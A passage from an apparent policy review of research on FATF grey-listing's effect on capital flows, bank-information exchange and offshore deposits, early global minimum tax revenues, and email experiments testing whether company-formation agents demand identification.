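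This is good evidence that a listed country does not typically lose 15 per cent of its bank liabilities, but weaker evidence that it loses nothing. The margin of error on the 47-country estimate runs from a fall of about 6 per cent to a rise of about 1 per cent. The comparison also has no controls, so it cannot separate the effect of a listing from other events at the time, which could hide a real loss as easily as they could create a false one.

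Case-Ruchala and Nance also tested for an effect on foreign holdings of shares and bonds, which investors can sell within a day. They found no significant effect, but their data were annual and the estimate was very imprecise. With all the listed countries included, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 25 per cent to a rise of about 17 per cent.

### The IMF estimate of 7.6 per cent

Kida and Paetzold used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging or developing economies, 28 of which FATF had listed. They started with 37 basic variables and expanded these into 2,842 by adding changes over time and combinations. They then chose their controls with lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction, rather than picking a few by judgement. They ran it once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and once to find those that predict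 a listing, and controlled for both sets.

They estimate that inflows are lower by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP around the time of a listing. Foreign direct investment falls by 3.0 per cent of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9 per cent, and other inflows, such as bank loans and trade credit, by 3.6 per cent. They estimate each part separately, so the parts add up to more than the total.

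This is a very large effect. By Kida and Paetzold's comparison, only a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a bigger quarterly decline during the global financial crisis. An effect of that size is hard to believe, because the FATF does not ask banks to make extra checks on grey-listed countries.

Kida and Paetzold's estimate also depends on how many quarters around the listing they include. The fall is 4.8 per cent of GDP with one quarter on either side, 5.8 with two, 7.6 with three and 8.2 with four. The average fall grows as the window widens, whereas it should have been largest close to the announcement if the announcement itself had scared investors away. They suggest that investors may react early or late, but accept that the wider window may also include the effects of other problems.

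Their 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly 4.6 to 10.5 per cent of GDP, describes only the uncertainty about the average loss. They misread it as the range that contains most countries' losses, but individual countries could lose much more or nothing at all. Listing periods made up only about 0.7 per cent of the data, so a few extreme cases could strongly influence the result.

### Two designs from the Inter-American Development Bank

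The most detailed study so far is Lagarda and Verastegui's, written for the Inter-American Development Bank in April 2026. It uses quarterly data on 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had listed at some point. It measures capital flows from the balance of payments, currency trading reported to the BIS, and the value of customers' payments between banks. The payments data cover only 2010 to 2017.

The study uses a panel design similar to the IMF's. It compares a country's flows in the quarters around its listing with the country's usual level and with flows in other countries at the same time. It selects controls with lasso and checks the results with a more flexible method that can detect nonlinear effects and interactions between variables. The window includes up to three quarters before the listing so that the estimate captures some of the effect of anticipation.

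Their other design, regression discontinuity in time, compared each country only with itself. Suppose a country's inflows were 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 4.7 per cent of GDP in the four quarters before the listing. The trend points to 4.6 per cent in the listing quarter. If the line through the following quarters starts at 3.2 per cent, the estimated effect is a drop of 1.4 points. A weakness that existed long before the listing, such as corrupt courts, cannot produce this sudden drop. But if banks were already slowly retreating, their retreat becomes part of the trend, so the method measures only the additional drop when FATF names the country.

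The table gives their main estimates as percentages of quarterly GDP.

| Money coming in | Average change around listing (panel) | Jump at listing | Jump at removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer payments through banks | −1.8 to −2.1 | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Capital inflows | −2.3 to −2.6 | −1.4 | +0.9 |
| Currency trading | −0.5 to −0.9 | −1.2 | +0.8 |

The results for currency trading are the least reliable, and some are not statistically significant. The other two measures agree fairly well. When Lagarda and Verastegui used the date of the first public announcement instead of the formal listing, the jump in bank payments was about 1.6 points rather than 1.3, which suggests that some banks respond before the formal listing.

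Capital outflows rose by 1.2 to 1.9 per cent of quarterly GDP. Outflows include repayments of loans that foreign banks decline to renew, so the rise need not mean that residents moved more of their savings abroad.

The estimate should be treated with caution because the study's list of episodes goes back to June 2000, and so mixes FATF's old list of non-cooperative countries with the milder grey list. More than 20 of the listings also date from February 2010, so any other shock in that quarter could affect the estimate. Lagarda and Verastegui found no jump in oil prices or American interest rates at the listing dates. They also gave each country false listing dates 500 times, and the false estimates clustered around zero. Most reassuringly, when they restricted all three measures to late 2010 onwards, which leaves out both the old list and February 2010, capital inflows still dropped by 1.5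 points at listing.

The number of cases is small, though. Without the countries that FATF listed more than once, only 13 listings remain for bank payments and 25 for capital inflows, and the estimated drops shrink to 1.0 and 1.3 points.

### How banks might react to a listing

Lagarda and Verastegui think banks' software causes much of the drop. Many banks keep a table of country risks that they update when FATF publishes its statement. An employee then has to check payments that used to go through automatically, which takes time and costs money. Their payments data fit this explanation. After a listing, the number of foreign partners sending payments to the country declined and stayed lower for several quarters, while the number receiving payments from it hardly changed.

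Case-Ruchala and Nance heard a different account in interviews with bank compliance staff. One head of compliance named the American, EU, British and UN lists, and said there were many more. Banks also buy detailed information on individual clients and their associates, which makes a mark against an entire country look crude. Banks have to show regulators that their systems include the FATF list, but Case-Ruchala and Nance doubt that regulators look at how much weight banks give it.

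These interviews were few and preliminary, and the two accounts can both be right for different clients. The FATF list adds little to the thick file on a large oil company, but it may count for more with a small tea exporter whose file is thin.

### Who loses most, and how much comes back

The losses are concentrated in emerging and developing economies. In Lagarda and Verastegui's panel estimates, bank payments into these countries fell by 2.1 per cent of quarterly GDP, compared with 0.9 per cent in advanced economies, where the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. Capital inflows fell by 2.5 per cent in emerging and developing economies and 1.2 per cent in advanced economies.

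Open economies also lose more than closed ones. Bank payments fell by 2.1 per cent of GDP in countries that trade a lot and by 1.5 per cent in countries that trade less, and the gap was similar between countries with few restrictions on moving capital and those with many. Havens are very open, which suggests that a listing hurts them badly. But the smallest havens probably lack the quarterly GDP figures that these studies need, so the estimates may entirely omit places such as Nauru and the Cook Islands, which have both been on FATF's lists.

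After FATF removes a country from the list, inflows recover only 40 to 70 per cent of the original drop, according to Lagarda and Verastegui. They suggest that a foreign bank can close a relationship quickly but needs time and money to rebuild it, which would make even a short listing expensive for the country.

The partial recovery is uncertain, however. The estimated rebound in capital inflows is 0.9 points, with a confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.6. Since the original drop was 1.4 points, the data are consistent with a full recovery. The rebound in bank payments is even less certain. Lagarda and Verastegui mark it as statistically significant, but their standard errors are too large to support that.

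### Why the percentages cannot be compared directly

The falls of 15 per cent and 7.6 per cent can't be compared directly because they are percentages of different things. A hypothetical country might have a GDP of $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter. It might also have cross-border bank liabilities of $4 billion and receive 100,000 payments a month from abroad.

| Study | What falls | Estimate | In the imagined country |
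|---|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | Number of payments received | 7–10% | 7,000–10,000 fewer payments a month |
| Morse | Stock of bank liabilities | 15% | About $600 million less in total |
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows | 7.6% of quarterly GDP | $760 million less per quarter |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Capital inflows | 1.4–2.6% of quarterly GDP | $140–260 million less per quarter |

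Only the last two rows measure the same thing, and their estimates differ by a factor of three to five. If this country normally received $500 million a quarter, the IMF estimate would mean foreigners were taking out more than they put in. The 2026 estimates would leave it with roughly half to three-quarters of its usual inflow.

Lagarda and Verastegui's annual figures look much milder because they average the loss over all the years in the data for countries that FATF ever listed, including the years when those countries were off the list. Their highest estimate of the loss in capital inflows, 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, becomes 0.6 per cent of annual GDP. If the imagined country lost $260 million in each of four quarters on the list, it would lose $1.04 billion in the year, which is still 2.6 per cent of GDP. The study does not establish that the loss lasts that long, because it covers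 only the few quarters around a listing.

### Lawful and criminal money

None of these studies measures whether money laundering fell, because balance-of-payments statistics and payment records do not separate criminal transfers from lawful ones. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern the reaction of banks and investors, and that measuring the effect on crime would need different data. They also argue that the drop in flows is too big to consist only of dirty money, so lawful businesses must be affected too.

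Grey-listing could have only a small effect on launderers. A bank that turns away clients with little documentation may lose a legitimate tea exporter and keep a trafficker whose lawyers have supplied excellent paperwork.

Some money may also leave the banks without leaving the country's economy. Kida and Paetzold looked for this in "net errors and omissions", the part of the balance of payments that statisticians cannot account for. It rose slightly when FATF listed a country, but by much less than recorded inflows fell. Their data end in 2017, before stablecoins (digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar) became an easy way to move money outside banks. Lagarda and Verastegui's data on currency trading do not cover stablecoins or money-transfer specialists. If launderers switched to these channels, recorded inflows would fall even if the amount of laundering did not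 change.

### Other reasons governments comply

Countries change their laws under FATF pressure, and Morse has evidence that the lists speed this up. Listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than unlisted countries, and the difference was greater for countries with closer ties to foreign banks. Case-Ruchala and Nance accept this finding. They dispute only whether investors actually leave listed countries, which is the supposed link between listing and legal change.

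Governments might comply because they expect investors to leave, whether or not investors actually do. When Nance asked a German finance ministry official for an example of a listing causing financial harm, the official replied, "It's simply believed." Closer ties to foreign banks would make a government more afraid, so Morse's finding fits this explanation as well as her own. Research can also strengthen this belief, since a finance minister who reads an IMF estimate of 7.6 per cent of GDP has good reason to comply quickly, even if the true figure is a fifth of that.

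Embarrassment may also be enough to make governments comply. The political scientist Beth Simmons argued in 2001 that the United States was unwilling to bear the cost of enforcing the standards and relied on peer pressure to shame governments into adopting them. FATF had no list of non-members for its first eleven years. Its members could not agree on a "white list" of countries with good systems, and they relied mainly on reviewing one another. When two members, Austria and Turkey, persistently fell short, FATF developed a procedure for warning, naming and possibly expelling members. Expulsion threatened a government's standing among its peers more directly than it threatened its banks.

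Sharman explains the effect of listing through both shame and money. A listing marks a country as a bad actor, and local bankers who fear for their business then press their government for reform. On this account, foreign investors need not react, because the local bankers act first.

Other scholars give more weight to persuasion. Rainer Hülsse argues that FATF convinced officials that money laundering was a serious problem. He and Dieter Kerwer argue that it then presented its own expertise as the right solution. Nance goes further and claims that FATF has had less influence when it emphasised enforcement over sharing knowledge. This claim is hard to prove, since FATF may turn to enforcement because persuasion has stopped working.

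These explanations differ on which countries can safely ignore a listing. If governments respond to lost money, a haven whose clients do not use cautious banks has little to fear. If they respond to embarrassment, a government that is already isolated can hold out, even if its people would gain from foreign investment. If they respond to persuasion, officials who are unwilling to listen can ignore a listing. Iran and North Korea, the two countries facing countermeasures, fit all three descriptions, so their cases do not show which explanation is right.

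## Statistical studies of hidden deposits and shifted profits

When Switzerland agrees to pass bank information to France, a surgeon in Lyon with undeclared money in Zurich can bring it home, declare it and leave it where it is, or move it to a haven that does not cooperate. Evasion falls unless he chooses the uncooperative haven. Economists cannot observe his choice, so they look for evidence of it in deposit statistics and tax records. They similarly study multinationals through company accounts. The evidence on exchanging bank information covers more than a decade, but the evidence on the minimum tax comes mostly from its first year, 2024.

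### Deposits after the 2009 treaties

In August 2009 France and Switzerland agreed to exchange bank information on request. *The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) describes the case of one of France's richest people, who had $160 million in two undeclared Swiss accounts. In a taped conversation, her wealth manager told her it was too risky to leave the money there or to bring it home, and suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money went back to France only after newspapers had covered the tapes.

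Johannesen and Zucman used confidential BIS data on 13 havens to find out whether other depositors followed the same advice. The data show, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks in each quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. After a country signed a treaty with a haven, its residents' deposits there fell by about 11 per cent compared with pairs of countries that had not signed. Deposits between banks, which the treaties should not affect, did not change, so it is unlikely that the havens that signed were losing business for other reasons.

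Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, so the money seems to have moved from one haven to another. Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met the OECD standard, lost 15 per cent of its deposits, while Cyprus, which signed two, gained 60 per cent. When France signed a treaty with one haven, French deposits rose by about 1.2 per cent in each haven that had no treaty with France, but did not rise in havens that had one.

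Suppose French residents keep €100 billion in havens, a tenth of it in Switzerland, and France has no treaties yet. If France signs a treaty with Switzerland, then by these estimates about €1.1 billion leaves Swiss banks and about the same amount arrives in other havens, so France gains almost nothing.

The evidence that deposits moved between havens is weaker than the evidence that they fell. When Johannesen and Zucman controlled for everything that changed from year to year in each haven and each depositor country, they still found a modest fall but could no longer detect the shift. That test is very demanding, however, because it cannot distinguish a haven that attracts money from everywhere by signing no treaties from one that attracts it for other reasons that year.

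Most evaders did not move their money. Johannesen and Zucman assume that evaders own about half of the deposits, so an 11 per cent fall overall means about 22 per cent of evaders' money left. The other evaders had little to fear, since the United States made only 894 requests under its more than 80 treaties from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Depositors also reacted to new treaties but not to changes in havens' own laws that had the same legal effect, which suggests many were responding to news coverage.

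These results fit the hold-out model, and Johannesen and Zucman, like Elsayyad and Konrad, favour one agreement covering all havens at once.

### Deposits after automatic exchange

Automatic exchange came closer to such an agreement, and deposits fell further. *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) compares havens with other countries from 2014 to 2017 and estimates that the Common Reporting Standard reduced cross-border deposits in havens by 11.5 per cent. The first exchanges took place in September 2017, so most of this fall must have come from people who acted before any tax office had received their data.

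Casi and colleagues also found that the United States, which never joined the standard, became an attractive place for these deposits. Some of the money had therefore moved to a country that would not report it in full and that is much harder to pressure than Cyprus or Panama.

*Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres* (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, 2019), an OECD paper, covers a longer period. Foreign-owned deposits in these centres fell by 24 per cent, or $410 billion, between 2008 and 2019. The start of automatic exchange was associated with a fall of 22 per cent, and exchange on request with a fall of about 10 per cent in its early years, close to Johannesen and Zucman's estimate. Voluntary disclosure programmes, in which governments typically offer evaders lower penalties for confessing, did not explain the results.

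In comments published by the BIS (2019), a discussant of the OECD paper pointed to errors in the variables that recorded when each policy applied. The discussant also wanted the analysis to control for country risk and consider reasons for holding money offshore other than tax evasion. If a company moved its cash out of Cyprus because it feared a bank failure, this could be misread as a response to information exchange. Random errors in the dates would usually make the estimated effect too small, but a missing variable could bias it either way. The OECD also designed the standard it was assessing. The true effect may be smaller than 22 per cent, but Casi and colleagues also found a fall using a different design.

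### How much wealth remains hidden

Deposits are a poor measure of evasion. A tax evader could declare his Zurich account and leave the money there, and the evasion would end without changing the deposit figures. Deposits are also only part of what people keep offshore. Johannesen and Zucman cite Swiss central bank figures showing that foreigners held about a quarter of their Swiss assets as deposits and the rest as shares and bonds. If the evader owns his account through a Panamanian company, the BIS counts the money as Panama's. Almost a quarter of all haven deposits belonged on paper to residents of other havens.

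The best estimate of evasion itself comes from Denmark. In *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, a policy brief for the EU Tax Observatory, Parrinello (2026) reports that automatic exchange may have closed up to 70 per cent of the country's offshore tax gap, the tax it loses on wealth hidden abroad. Researchers working with the Danish tax administration used its data to estimate how much previously hidden wealth had become visible. Before the reforms, owners worldwide failed to report more than 90 per cent of offshore wealth. If Danes had been hiding 90 of every 100 kroner they held offshore, a 70 per cent cut would leave about 27 hidden.

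Offshore wealth has not fallen and still equals about 7 per cent of world GDP. Tax offices can now see much more of it, so bankers in havens have lost some of their secrecy business but kept many of their clients' assets.

The Danish result probably overstates what most countries have achieved, because bank reports help only if a tax office can match them to its own taxpayers and act on them. The havens also have to collect the information properly. Parrinello cites research by Alstadsæter and colleagues showing that people brought up to 73 per cent more money home from havens that enforced the standard strictly, but that depositors did not respond where havens enforced it weakly.

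A preliminary comparison also suggests that the wealth havens report under the standard is about 40 per cent below independent estimates of what they hold. Some of the unreported wealth may be in accounts exempt from reporting, and some owners may declare it themselves, so the gap is not a measure of tax evasion. But it is too large to treat Denmark as typical.

The Global Forum, which reviews how countries exchange tax information, claims its members have identified €135 billion in additional tax since 2009, according to RegFollower. The total does not show how much of that tax governments would have found without exchanging information.

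### What bank reports leave out

Shell companies cause the largest known gap in the reports. In 16 countries that shared data with researchers, companies and other legal entities owned 3 per cent of the reported accounts but 48 per cent of the wealth in them. About half of that wealth belonged to "active" companies, which are supposed to run real businesses and whose owners the bank does not have to report. The bank decides which companies are active, starting from what the customer tells it.

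The remaining half belonged to shell companies whose owners the bank must report. Tax offices in Denmark and Britain could match only 60 per cent of these companies to their real owners. Tax authorities that shared figures matched between 82 and 96 per cent of the accounts that people hold in their own names.

Banks do not always have to report the accounts they hold. Bomare and Collin, whose work Parrinello summarises, used leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man. They found that for 81 per cent of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there, the duty to report fell on someone other than the bank, such as a fund, a broker or a trust company. An account holder who controls the fund that owns his account is in effect reporting on himself.

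Owners can also switch to assets that the standard does not cover. About 9 per cent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British property. In the deposit studies, this money looks the same as money that evaders brought home and declared. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to exchange data on crypto assets and 50 to exchange data on property. Parrinello expects the first exchanges in 2028.

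Depositors can also keep their bank from reporting them to their home tax authority by buying a passport, sometimes for as little as $100,000. A French surgeon could buy citizenship of a Caribbean island and tell his bank that he lives there, and the bank would then send his data to the island instead of France. Langenmayr and Zyska found that haven deposits attributed to countries that sell citizenship rose by about 50 per cent after the sales began. Few islands have enough wealthy residents to explain such a rise.

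### What the minimum tax should raise

Shifted profits are harder to measure than hidden deposits. Researchers can see that a group books €100 million on an island with 12 employees, but they have to estimate how much it would have booked there without the tax advantage. *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) cites studies of company data from France, Britain and the United States that all confirm the importance of havens. The OECD estimated that governments lost $100 billion to $240 billion a year to corporate tax avoidance, or 4 to 10 per cent of global corporate tax revenue.

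OECD forecasts of revenue from the minimum tax have changed a great deal. The percentages below are shares of global corporate tax receipts. The figures for 2020 and 2024 come from *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (Michel, 2026), an article by a tax specialist at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank.

| Published | What the figure covers | Extra revenue |
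|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Both pillars of the planned tax deal | About 4% |
| 2023 | Minimum tax | 9% |
| 2024 | Minimum tax | 6.5–8.1% |
| July 2026 | Minimum tax, including the American exemption | 3.2–5.4% |
| July 2026 | Estimate for 2024 only | 2.4–3.4% |

The 2023 forecast of revenue from the global minimum tax was about $220 billion a year, according to International Tax Review's *Two-pillar solution will lead to more tax revenues, says OECD*. The 2026 forecast is $91 billion to $155 billion, according to EY (2026). Michel argues that the early forecasts relied on old data that overstated profit shifting, assumed that nearly every country would adopt the tax, and ignored the exemptions that any political deal would need. He is right that the forecasts were too high, but a tax can raise less than expected and still reduce profit shifting.

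The OECD (2026) expects the tax to reduce profit shifting by between 22.6 and 44.6 per cent. Even in the best case, more than half of the shifted profits would remain in the havens. This is consistent with the case of the French manufacturer, which still saves €10.3 million by keeping its profit on the island.

The 2026 forecast includes the exemption for American groups, but the OECD also updated its data and its list of participating countries. The fall from the 2024 forecast therefore does not show how much the exemption costs.

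### How companies responded in 2024

*MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, an OECD working paper, uses the €750 million threshold as a natural experiment, comparing groups just above it with those just below, before and after the tax began. Michel reports that the average effective tax rate of covered groups rose by 1.7 percentage points. The researchers found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment.

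They then estimated first-year revenue of €79 billion to €109 billion from the higher tax rates, not from government accounts, as Euronext's *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue not job losses* reports. Groups just above the threshold are the smallest that pay the tax, so they may be a poor guide to much larger groups such as Apple or Microsoft.

The data also describe each group as a whole. If a French group's tax rate rises from 18 to 20 per cent, the group may have brought profits back to France or left them in a haven that now charges top-up tax. The study therefore shows that companies paid more tax, but not whether havens lost business.

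Michel argues that one year is too short to detect harm to investment, and that other research on tax and investment implies that investment will eventually fall by about 8 per cent. One year of data cannot rule that out, but he concedes that the substance carve-out currently protects new physical investment. A fall of that size is therefore less likely while the carve-out remains generous.

The study's estimate of the rise in tax rates was larger when the researchers left out American groups, so those groups had contributed less to it. Michel concludes that exempting them has not materially weakened the tax. That may be true for 2024, but data from that year cannot show how many havens will now forgo a domestic top-up tax to attract American subsidiaries, or how many companies will move.

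### The first receipts

Companies had to file their first returns, covering 2024, by mid-2026. The governments that have since published figures have had very different results.

Ireland expects to collect about €2 billion in top-up tax in 2026 and had received most of it by the end of October, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Ireland forecasts €5 billion for 2027, because a few companies will pay for two tax periods that year, and about €3 billion a year after that. The companies whose accounts The Irish Times examined are all American. Apple's main Irish company set aside $1.4 billion for the tax in the year to September 2025. Regeneron, a biotechnology firm, owed $120 million in top-up tax and about $597 million in other corporation tax. The top-up added almost exactly a fifth to its bill, as we would expect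 when the rate rises from 12.5 to 15 per cent.

Observers cited by Bloomberg Government expect domestic top-up taxes like Ireland's, which still apply to American groups, to help preserve the minimum tax's effect. But the Irish forecast assumes that the profits will stay in Ireland.

Companies in Hungary declared 52.4 billion forints of top-up tax for 2024, equal to about 5 per cent of the country's ordinary corporate tax revenue. Portfolio's *Százmilliárdos extra bevételt remél a Tisza-kormány, de a cégek döntő többsége egyetlen* (2026) reports that only 128 of 3,349 returns showed any tax due. Hungary's corporate tax rate is 9 per cent, but companies can also count a local business tax, an innovation levy and a tax on energy suppliers towards the 15 per cent minimum. The government had earlier forecast a gain of 96.4 billion forints a year, though Portfolio warns that a budget forecast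 and a total from tax returns measure different things.

Hungary now plans to raise the ordinary rate for large companies to 15 per cent in 2027. Most of these companies owe no top-up tax, so the increase would affect many that the minimum tax does not.

Switzerland's 50 largest listed groups would pay about CHF564 million in top-up taxes at home and abroad for 2025, 132 per cent more than for 2024. Deloitte based this estimate on their annual reports, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss tax revenues get bump from OECD minimum tax rate* (2026). It leaves out the Swiss subsidiaries of foreign groups. Deloitte doubts that the government will reach the CHF1.5 billion to CHF3.5 billion it expected, partly because of the American exemption. Two companies account for three-quarters of the CHF564 million, so the total could change sharply if either moved its profits.

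## Experiments that asked for anonymous companies

FATF requires every country to make sure its authorities can find out who really owns a company, including a shell company that does no business of its own. This usually depends on company-formation agents, the firms that register companies for clients. If the agent never asked for a passport, the police have no identity record to request. Researchers can't tell from data on deposits and payments whether agents ask, but they can find out by posing as customers.

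Officials who searched a plane in Bangkok in December 2009 found North Korean weapons bound for Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and there was no information on who controlled the company. According to *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014), a New Zealand court convicted a woman named Lu Zhang on 74 counts of giving a false address. Everything else the agent, the GT Group, had done was legal in New Zealand.

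### Sharman's test of 54 agents

Sharman (2010), in *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, posed as a customer and emailed 54 agents in 22 countries. He used his own name and said he was a consultant who wanted confidentiality and low taxes. Consultancy is a common cover story for bribes because nobody can easily check whether the advice was worth the fee. Forty-five agents offered him a company, and 17 of them did not ask for proof of identity.

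| Where the agent was | Offered a company | Required proof of identity | Required none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havens | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| United States | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Other OECD countries | 13 | 4 | 9 |

Seven of the nine in the bottom row were British. Some agents sold companies from more than 30 jurisdictions, so strict agents in a haven don't fully protect its register. For example, an agent in Uruguay offered Sharman a Seychelles company without asking who he was, while agents in the Seychelles refused.

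Anonymous bank accounts were harder to get. Only five of the 17 agents would arrange one without certified identification. Sharman then bought two companies with accounts to compare them. The first, a Seychelles company with an account in Cyprus, cost €1,754. The Cypriot bank required a notarised copy of his passport, a bank reference, a utility bill and a long questionnaire. The second, a Nevada company with an account at one of the five largest American banks, cost $3,695. The agent and the bank asked only for an uncertified scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address.

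Four American agents are too few to judge the whole country by. But Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* mentions that a journalist from NPR, the American public radio network, repeated the exercise in 2012 and had to show identification in Belize but not in Delaware.

### A randomised test in 182 countries

Findley, Nielson and Sharman's 2012 report, also called *Global Shell Games*, describes a larger test. The researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants and hiding that they were writing from the United States. Nearly half of the agents were American, and the researchers tested most of these separately.

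Every email said that the consultant wanted to limit his tax and legal liability and valued confidentiality. It asked what a company would cost and what identity documents he would need. The rest of the message varied:

- **Plain request:** the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand.
- **FATF:** he added that FATF requires identification.
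- **Penalties:** he also mentioned that breaking the rules could bring legal penalties. American agents instead read that the IRS enforces disclosure.
- **Extra payment:** he offered to pay a premium for confidentiality.
- **Corruption:** he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement.
- **Terrorism:** he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

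The researchers assigned the messages at random, so each message went to a similar mix of careful and careless agents. If agents who received the terrorism message replied less often, the message was the likely cause.

Two people independently classified each reply. Agents complied fully if they asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID, usually a passport. Asking for an uncertified scan counted as partial compliance, because a scan is easier to fake. The table shows the results for the international sample, which included only 63 American agents, as percentages of all emails sent.

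| Message | Certified ID | Weaker ID | No ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 19 | 16 | 9 | 11 | 45 |
| FATF | 17 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 49 |
| Penalties | 16 | 19 | 8 | 8 | 50 |
| Extra payment | 14 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 50 |
| Corruption | 15 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 54 |
| Terrorism | 15 | 11 | 5 | 10 | 58 |

Across both samples, 48 per cent of the replies failed to ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none at all.

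### What changed the agents' behaviour

Telling agents about the FATF rule made almost no difference, so Findley and colleagues conclude that ignorance was not the main problem. Mentioning FATF penalties did not significantly reduce anonymous offers either. In the American sample, however, mentioning the IRS cut anonymous offers from 11 to 8 per cent of emails. The IRS can audit American agents, but FATF has no power over agents in any country.

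The effect of the extra payment is less clear. Demands for certified identification fell from 19 to 14 per cent, a drop Findley and colleagues call precipitous. Offers that required no identification also fell, but that change was small enough to be due to chance. The extra payment seems to have made some agents less strict without making anonymous companies easier to get.

Agents were less likely to answer the suspicious customers. The corruption message raised the share who did not reply by nine percentage points, and the terrorism message raised it by 13. Among agents who did reply, the suggestion of corruption made little difference. By the report's counts, 33 per cent of those who replied to the corruption message asked for certified identification, compared with 34 per cent of those who replied to the plain request. FATF's guidance calls for more checks on riskier customers, but these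 agents did not make them.

An agent's failure to reply is generally poor evidence of caution. The researchers later wrote to the agents who had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. In the international sample, 91 per cent did not answer that message either.

The report also gives a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer has to approach to get one offer with no identity check. It was about 12 for the plain request and 18 or 19 for the terrorism message, so a terrorist financier would have to email six or seven more agents on average.

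### Havens did better than rich countries

A customer would have to approach an average of 25 agents in havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones before being offered an anonymous company. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered a company without asking for identification. American firms that specialise in forming companies were laxer than those in any other country except Kenya. Of the American agents who replied, 42 per cent asked for no documents, compared with 17 per cent in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 agents in the American sample asked for a certified document. Agents in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada, the states most likely to sell companies to foreigners, were among the laxest.

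Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed about 2,200 emails to 1,639 agents in 176 countries, all from consultants who claimed to live in rich countries. Agents in havens asked for certified identification in 36.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 14 per cent in OECD countries and 10 per cent in developing countries. Findley and colleagues had argued that poor countries' better record showed that enforcement was cheap. The 2017 results weaken that argument. Agents in developing countries made fewer anonymous offers than those in OECD countries, but they also asked for certified documents less often, and more than half never replied.

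The good record of havens is easier to explain. Nearly all havens licensed their agents, while Britain and the United States left theirs unregulated at the time of Sharman's test. Havens also depended on the business and could not risk a FATF blacklisting. Agents there seem to have known this. When the consultant mentioned penalties, the share of haven agents who asked for certified documents fell from 40 to 24 per cent, and the share who did not reply rose from 35 to 45 per cent. Some agents who would normally have checked his passport apparently chose not to reply. None of the added messages significantly changed how agents in OECD countries behaved.

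These experiments provide some of the best evidence that pressure on havens changed how agents there behave as well as the laws. But the researchers could randomise only the messages, not the countries, so haven agents may also be more careful because they are larger or more specialised, or because they routinely serve foreign customers.

### FATF's marks against agents' replies

Allred and colleagues compared the agents' behaviour with the marks that FATF's evaluations had given each country's laws. The marks for customer checks, whether by banks or by agents and other non-bank businesses, did not predict compliance. For each step up in the mark for the Recommendation on company ownership, agents' compliance was about six percentage points higher, but those marks explained less than 4 per cent of the differences between countries.

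This relationship probably looks weak partly because of the data. Of the 162 countries marked on checks by agents and similar businesses, 70 per cent had the lowest mark and none had the highest, so the marks could not separate good countries from bad ones. The sample also averaged only about nine agents per country. One careless agent would lower a country's score by 11 points, and that much noise would hide a moderate relationship.

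Still, a good predictor should have done better than 4 per cent. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), a guest post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, Sharman wrote that policymakers "don't even seem to know where the real problems lie". He and his co-authors argue that rich countries need to enforce their existing rules rather than pass new laws. The marks in the comparison were for laws on paper. FATF's newer evaluations, including the coming one of the United States, also rate effectiveness.

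### From an email to a company

In the large experiment, the researchers never bought a company, because signing documents under a false name would have been a crime. Once an agent had named its terms, they replied that their needs had been met. An agent that offered an anonymous company might therefore still have asked for a passport before delivering it.

Allred and colleagues think agents rarely changed their requirements partway through. In an earlier test, Sharman followed 45 agents to the final step, and none did. Agents also told the researchers that they want the paperwork settled early because delays cost them money. But some sellers may be dishonest. Sharman opened accounts at a bank that claimed to have a Somali licence, and he could deposit money but not withdraw it.

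In other ways, the tests may make anonymous companies look harder to get than they are. The researchers found most agents through internet searches, and firms that advertise are visible to regulators as well as customers. Sharman's interviews suggested that smaller, more private agents rely on referrals from bankers and lawyers. A criminal with the right introduction might get an anonymous company more easily than a stranger writing from a free email account.

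The emails also do not measure how much crime the companies serve. If 9 per cent of requests produce an anonymous offer, that does not mean 9 per cent of companies are anonymous, or that criminals own them. Most shell companies have lawful uses. The share hardly matters to a determined criminal, who can keep writing until he finds one willing agent.

*Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman 2022), a World Bank study that also used thousands of test emails, examines nominees, people who act for whoever really controls a company. A nominee director can supply genuine documents, such as a certified passport, while the owner stays hidden.

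### Banks and the second round

ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes how the three researchers later set up 12 real companies, in places that included the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea, Delaware and New Zealand. They then asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms to open accounts for the companies.

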